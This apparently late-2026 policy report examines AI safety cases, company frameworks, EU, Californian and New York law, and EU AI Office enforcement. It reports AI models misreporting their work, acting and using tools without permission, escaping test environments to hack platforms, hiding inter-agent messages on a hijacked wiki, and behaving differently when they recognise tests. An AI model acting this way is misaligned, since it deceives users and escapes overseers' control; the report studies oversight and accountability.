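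They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Greenblatt, a critic from within the alignment field, has argued that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development.

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, the original proposal for AI, uses release as its main example. But it also says that a case could inform the decision to begin training, and that in some industries work on the case starts before the system exists. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge such passages in the AI literature but find them too brief.

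OpenAI has since begun to apply the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, summarises the main checks:

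- Someone outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent report on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond.
- The senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

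The dissent report is a good answer to the worry about paper safety if staff feel free to write a harsh one. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and left staff unsure what conduct the company allowed. This is the dismissed employees' own account, but an outside reviewer of an OpenAI safety case would have reason to ask who wrote the dissent report and what protection they had.

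The critics are right about timing, but the comparison with aircraft is limited because no developer can yet point to a design decision that makes a model honest, as an engineer can explain why a stronger blade survives a bird strike. Evidence from training is still valuable because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, but it cannot change the record of its training data. That record helped the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game.

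### How Anthropic rates its own models

Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. Its February 2026 report goes through ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm, such as sabotaging research at other AI companies or distorting decisions in major governments. It also describes the company's measures against such risks and gives overall assessments.

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable and worked more independently than earlier ones, but the company's monitoring and alignment assessments had also improved. Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

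An early version of that report expressed confidence in an achievable path to keeping risks low. A later version claims only a path to significant improvement on the alignment failures that Anthropic had already found in Mythos Preview. The narrower claim is easier to check, but it leaves open whether Anthropic can keep the risk from later models low.

The ratings are hard for outsiders to check. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the risk rating in the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. If the summary had given a probability, readers would have known how much the correction mattered.

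Anthropic also relied on Fable 5's rating of very low alignment risk when it gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating, reasoning that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and that tests had found no new alignment concerns. This is reasonable if Fable 5's rating was right. But Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so after the attacks in AISI's July tests, the comparison supported Opus 5's rating less than it had seemed to, even if that rating was right.

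In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. When it rated Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again said the incidents had made it less certain. In November it also rated Mythos 5.2 "low". That model's choices often appeared to be influenced by its awareness of being tested, so a reviewer should ask how much of the case for the rating relies on tests the model could recognise.

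Anthropic sets the standard for these ratings in its own Responsible Scaling Policy and decides whether its models meet that standard. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds for abilities and more on overall judgements of risk. Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the specific tests, so those tests could no longer determine how much risk the model posed. An overall judgement can use more evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to say that a model has failed.

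Outside review covers only part of these arguments. METR tested Fable 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research, but that is a separate question from whether the model is aligned. Anthropic showed an internal stress-testing team some passages that it removed from the public version of its April report, so commentators have to rely on an incomplete text. When Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release a stronger internal model, "Model 2", thezvi could only list possible reasons in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including that the model was too specialised or too dangerous.

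### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Astra was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

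OpenAI did not need a complete safety case to reach this decision, because strong evidence against one necessary claim defeats the whole argument. The decision is also good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercially important release, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that pass.

*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model fell short of OpenAI's own standards. Both problems Jain described were declines from the previous model, so that model seems to have served as at least part of the standard. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it approved Opus 5. Such comparisons work well for detecting that a new model is worse, but they cannot show that the old one was safe enough.

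Companies that set their own standards can also reach different decisions at the same time. In August, OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted its own measures were strong enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines its thresholds, after Astra had approached one of them. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but a reviewer judging a safety case against that threshold needs to know which version applied and why it changed.

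OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds for AI developers. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more capable systems. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

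## What do current laws require developers to show?

Current laws on frontier models mostly require developers to follow a process, such as testing the model and publishing a safety policy, rather than to achieve a result, such as a model that is safe enough to release. The laws make developers consider the risk of losing control of a model, but none of the main ones requires them to prove that the model is aligned.

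### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". In practice, these are models whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, plus any others that the AI Office designates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, lists four duties for developers under the article: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers may do the evaluation themselves. The duty to mitigate comes closest to requiring a result, but the Act does not specify which measures would be enough.

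The safety chapter of the Code of Practice gives the details. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the risks that signatories have to assess and manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Signatories also have to guard against insiders who might steal a model. Under the Code, these insiders include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

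The Code goes further than the Act by calling for independent outside evaluators for each new model. They should get adequate access, which may include activations, chains of thought and a version of the model with few safeguards, as far as security allows. It recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Evaluators would need access to activations to use probes, but the wording "may include" lets developers offer less.

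A developer does not need outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones, or if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The second exception could allow a mistake about one model to carry over to the next. Anthropic's use of Fable 5's rating to support Opus 5's has the same weakness. Companies objected that requiring outside evaluators went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

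### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The full set of duties falls on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they have to:

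- publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

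These duties all concern process. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and it can meet the reporting rule by stating that no outside evaluator took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a truthful report that a model is dangerous would satisfy that rule. Whether the developer then had to hold the model back would depend on what it had promised in its own framework.

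The law covers loss of control through its definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by evading the control of its developer or user. The developer's framework also has to address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight.

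The definition of a reportable incident is narrower. It includes loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The worst attack in AISI's July tests would probably not qualify, because Mythos 5 deceived an outside software maintainer, not Anthropic, and nobody was hurt.

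New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a replacement text on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The new text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as SB 53. But it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. The statement must list owners, addresses and contacts, so it is closer to a company registration than to a safety check.

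The final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped the requirement for outside audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved, does require outside evaluation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Seth and Sankarapu group it with the European and Californian laws, which accept documented risk management, testing and incident reports as evidence of safety. But they relied on secondary sources for the Korean Act, and their short entry does not establish what the Act requires on loss of control.

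### What the companies' own frameworks promise

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so what the law demands depends on what the framework commits the developer to do. If the framework says the company "will" pause development when a model passes a threshold, continuing is a violation, but if it says the company "may" pause, the company complies either way. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to word their commitments vaguely.

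Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found a lot of such language. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions, and the four areas are weighted equally. One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

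Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Any of the companies could raise its score to 54% by matching its peers' best practice on every criterion.

The results were worst in the areas where alignment matters most. The median score was 6% for measures meant to provide assurance against loss of control. OpenAI listed properties that a safe model should have but gave no measurable thresholds for them. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and declined to attach explicit criteria for acceptable risk. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

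Some commitments also became weaker. In February 2025, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards. By August, the company said in its framework only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Companies can have good reasons for such changes, but outsiders can't judge the changes if companies don't explain them.

Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not conduct, so low scores don't prove that the companies behave badly. They also scored whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, so a company could do well with a clearly defined threshold that is far too high. Several scores were close judgements, although the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

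The scores are also an imperfect guide to what the law now makes binding. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but the researchers left it unscored because they considered the May policy more comprehensive.

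### What California gave up

California nearly adopted a law that required a result, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An early version relied on a "positive safety determination". The California Senate Judiciary Committee described this as a finding that the developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety. The developer would have had to consider before training whether it could make that finding. This was an absence claim about the model's abilities, not its objectives.

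Under the early version of SB 1047, the developer would have made the safety determination itself. The later version, in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, provided for outside auditors, but their job was to check whether the developer had complied with the law. Both versions are weaker than the third-party safety determinations that Seth and Sankarapu write the bill would have imposed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* adds that developers would have needed a "kill switch" for every copy of the model under their control.

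| Subject | SB 1047, late version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes its report |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | Optional, but the developer discloses how far it used them |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls | No requirement |
| Computing providers | Must know who their customers are | No duties |
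| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Loss of control | Not a separate category of risk | A separate category of risk |

The last row shows an improvement. CSIS found that, of the American bills it compared, SB 53 was the first to include loss of control in its list of risks. California therefore named this risk more clearly, but it asked developers to do less about it.

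Newsom objected partly to SB 1047's scope. He complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). He also warned that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

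SB 53 only partly addresses these objections. It too covers models based on their size rather than their use, and its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most of the duties. But it places a lighter burden on developers. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto proposed independent evaluation of models in its June 2025 report, according to CSIS. Lawmakers added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 that July but removed it before the final vote. CSIS sees the removal as a sign that such requirements are fragile when industry opposes them.

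A respectable argument for dropping the release standard is that if nobody can reliably measure the risk from a misaligned model, courts and developers would have to guess what counts as an unreasonable risk. This argument does not apply to compliance audits, because auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure how far the law has got ahead of what outside checkers can do. They call the difference the audit gap. For each law or policy i, let A_i be the access that its evidence presupposes and V_i the access that independent checkers can currently get. The gap is the interval from V_i to A_i on a scale with five levels:

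1. Behavioural access covers only the model's outputs.
2. "Outside-the-box" access adds the developer's documents.
3. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as activations.
4. White-box access covers the full weights, the training data and the training process.
5. State-embedded access belongs to government bodies with special legal powers.

V_i is set at the highest level of access that AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. A law is green if checkers already have enough access. It is amber if they could get enough through a controlled arrangement, such as working on the model inside a secure facility. It is red if the access they would need is not in use at scale.

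The inventory has 21 entries from around the world. Seventeen are laws or policies adopted since 2019, and the other four, including SB 1047, are there for comparison. In the full table, 16 entries are amber, including Article 55, and three are red, including SB 53. A United Nations resolution has no colour. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme does best, with part green and part amber, because it mostly tests for things that outputs can show, such as bias and robustness.

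SB 1047 is also red, because it required methods that nobody was using. On this analysis, the veto removed a requirement that checkers were not ready to meet, but it did not improve their readiness.

The colours are less reliable than the argument behind them, because the authors assigned them by judgement and checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts. When they recoded the five most debatable amber entries as a test, they still found no law whose claims outsiders could check in full. But they expect other researchers to disagree about borderline cases.

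The different colours for Europe's Article 55 and California's SB 53 are especially doubtful. The table presupposes the same access for both laws (outputs plus documents), and the rule for V_i is also the same, so by the paper's own definition they should have the same colour. The paper marks SB 53 red because it interprets the law as requiring claims about the absence of hidden objectives. The law's text requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results, which they can do without claiming that their models have no hidden objectives. The paper also states that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although Kodama and Chen quote the clause that creates them.

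These errors do not affect the paper's central point about hidden objectives, which does not depend on the table. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim, even a true one, "fragile" if independent checkers cannot reproduce the evidence or if the evidence does not support the conclusion.

They recommend that laws state what behavioural tests can and cannot establish, and set different standards of evidence for claims about hidden properties. They also propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons:

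- A probe detects from the model's activations whether a request is of the relevant kind.
- An experiment alters parts of the network to find out which of them produce the refusals.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether that training created the mechanism.

An outside checker would reproduce all three inside a sealed computing environment, to keep the weights secret, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. That figure draws on Apollo Research's experiments, which covered only deception the researchers had arranged. Seth and Sankarapu think that the simpler parts are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models. If the pilot failed to produce evidence that others could reproduce, they would want governments to narrow the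 claims developers must support.

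## What can the EU AI Office do, and what has it done?

Unlike most outside checkers, the AI Office has legal powers over developers and can fine those that refuse to cooperate. The Act gives some of these powers to the European Commission as a whole, but the AI Office is the part that does the work. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Office had publicly used only the mildest one, the request for information.

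### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep. The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. That could include unpublished test results, such as how often a model suspected it was being tested.

Each request has to state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

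### Examining the model

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisers. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Act mentions access through an API (a connection that lets software send queries to a model) and through other technical means, including source code. Source code would reveal little without the model's weights, but the detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further. The Commission can demand:

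- the model's weights and access to the computers that host it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have;
- that the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

Testers who controlled the model's internal state could suppress its awareness of being tested and then repeat the test. Without logs of the tests, the developer would find it harder to learn what they were and train its next model to pass them. The list does not mention training data, which all the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game had, but the access that some employees have would presumably include it. On paper, this is far more access than outside checkers usually get under voluntary agreements.

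The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This may complicate the choice, because organisations such as METR and Apollo Research gained much of their experience with frontier models by working with their developers.

### Corrective measures and binding commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can require once it has found a problem. It can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to mitigate that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall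 it. These are all formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

The list omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, but the Commission can still fine a developer that breaches that article. Read literally, the list requires the Commission to evaluate a model before ordering mitigation, but not before ordering a withdrawal. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because it is the harsher step.

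In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if it sees initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power may matter more than the others for frontier models, because a full investigation could take longer than the time between model releases.

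A developer can also offer commitments during the Act's "structured dialogue" with the Commission. Suppose an AI agent has escaped from a test, and its developer offers to disconnect all such tests from the internet. The Commission can make that promise legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the developer breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it had closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by agreeing to change their conduct. A settlement brings quick results, but its value depends on what the developer promises. It is easy to check that a test network has been disconnected, but nobody could yet verify a promise to train only aligned models.

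### How high can the fines go?

Accounts of the maximum fine differ. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that refuse information or access. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a range for the whole Act of up to 7% of turnover.

The law's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request, gives a misleading answer, ignores a corrective measure or denies access for an evaluation. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

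Setting the same maximum fine for refusing access as for breaking the safety rules removes an incentive to refuse access. If the maximum for refusing were lower, a developer with a serious breach to hide might do better to keep inspectors out and pay the fine.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It first sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. When setting the amount, it considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the rules.

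### Who can raise the alarm?

The AI Office has several sources of information besides the developers. The European Commission announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and can lead to information requests, an evaluation and corrective measures. A third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise the panel to ask for information about a model.

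The panel's members, listed on the European Commission's website, include Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and Marius Hobbhahn, who have all written about the weaknesses of current testing. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor models' reasoning, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves.

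The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can report its developer through a separate channel. The AI Office promises to keep both kinds of report confidential. Insiders may be its best source on hidden problems, since a developer's staff can know about an incident long before anyone outside does.

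### The record up to December 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to the American radio station KFGO, the Commission said in May 2026 that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that Anthropic agreed in June to give access, after the EU had sought it for months. Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported that the company had made its offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

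By June Anthropic was already publishing risk ratings for Mythos 5, so a delay of a few months can leave inspectors examining a model that is no longer its developer's latest. The Commission can now set a deadline and fine a developer that misses it.

Two incidents that became public in July were the first test of the new powers. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, and that talks were under way.

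On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) separates the copyright questions, which went to the whole group, from safety questions for selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions, which covered:

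- how developers protect their models and buildings, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do about their recommendations;
- how developers monitor the use of their models after release.

A developer could answer all of these without giving direct evidence that its model is aligned. But the answers about outside evaluators would help the AI Office judge how much weight to give the developer's safety claims.

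In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents took over the disused site in the spring and passed messages to one another there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, but OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company spoke publicly.

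Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent its report, so outsiders can't tell whether the company complied. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki incident fits neither category well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. An agent can therefore behave in a clearly misaligned way without triggering either deadline, as long as it causes no measurable damage.

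A less publicised incident may be a clearer breach. In May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. The Commission has not announced a penalty.

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October as part of the inquiry into the July incidents. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

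On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson had said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, compulsory evaluation, corrective measure or fine against any developer of general-purpose models. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have met one of the conditions for evaluating the models itself.

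### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The July incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released. On a literal reading, the Act's duties would not apply to that model.

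The law's structure gives this reading some support. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. The strongest corrective measures are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer can't withdraw a model it has never offered to anyone.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Its position on RubyGems fits this view, since that incident also began in a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the July incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

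The Commission's best argument may be that one duty begins before release. Developers have to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. This duty would make little sense if the Act ignored models in development altogether, but it does not settle whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read the duties as covering development only when the company goes on to release the model. Under that interpretation, a developer could keep its most capable model for internal use and avoid the Act's safety duties for it. California's SB 53, by contrast, also covers internal use.

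The exemption covers only research done before a model goes on the market, so its wording would not protect a developer running further tests on a model it already sells. The Commission could also examine how a company assesses risks for its released models, and use the escape of an unreleased model as evidence that the company's procedures are poor.

Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, proposes checking whether companies have kept their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Pandit warns that a developer can respond to an investigation by shutting down the model and using another. He therefore wants regulators to clarify which preventive measures they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed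 the problem, which would do more than a recall for models in testing.

### Dialogue or early penalties?

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that, shortly before the powers took effect, SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to focus its limited staff on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

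The Commission calls technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient. Under the law, the AI Office "may" hold a structured dialogue before it sends a request or demands access, but it does not have to.

Dialogue has produced some results. Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before the public knew, and OpenAI voluntarily offered access to a model. But dialogue has worked less well when a company was reluctant or had something embarrassing to report. The Commission spent months seeking access to Mythos, received documents about the July incidents that it judged insufficient, and did not get the required report on RubyGems. That record is a reason for the Commission to use its compulsory powers early to get information and access, even if it takes longer over fines.

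Four months without a formal case is not unusually slow. Christoph points out that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks those proceedings still mattered because they persuaded platforms to take the rules seriously. If the Commission opens its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, they will fall within Touzet's six months.

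Enforcement also carries a diplomatic risk, because most of the leading developers are American. In July 2026, the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large technology companies. In response, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Next Web reports that he threatened "substantial" tariffs. These threats concerned a different law, and neither account links them to a decision by the AI Office. But the maximum AI Act fine for Google's parent company would be about ten times the €890 million fine.

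## What can the United States, Britain and China compel?

The American government forced two frontier models off the market in June 2026, but it mainly tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Britain's AISI tests alignment, but only when developers agree. China requires an assessment before a chatbot reaches the public, most of which concerns what the chatbot says.

### The American scheme for voluntary access

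President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

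Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that deceives its users but is poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

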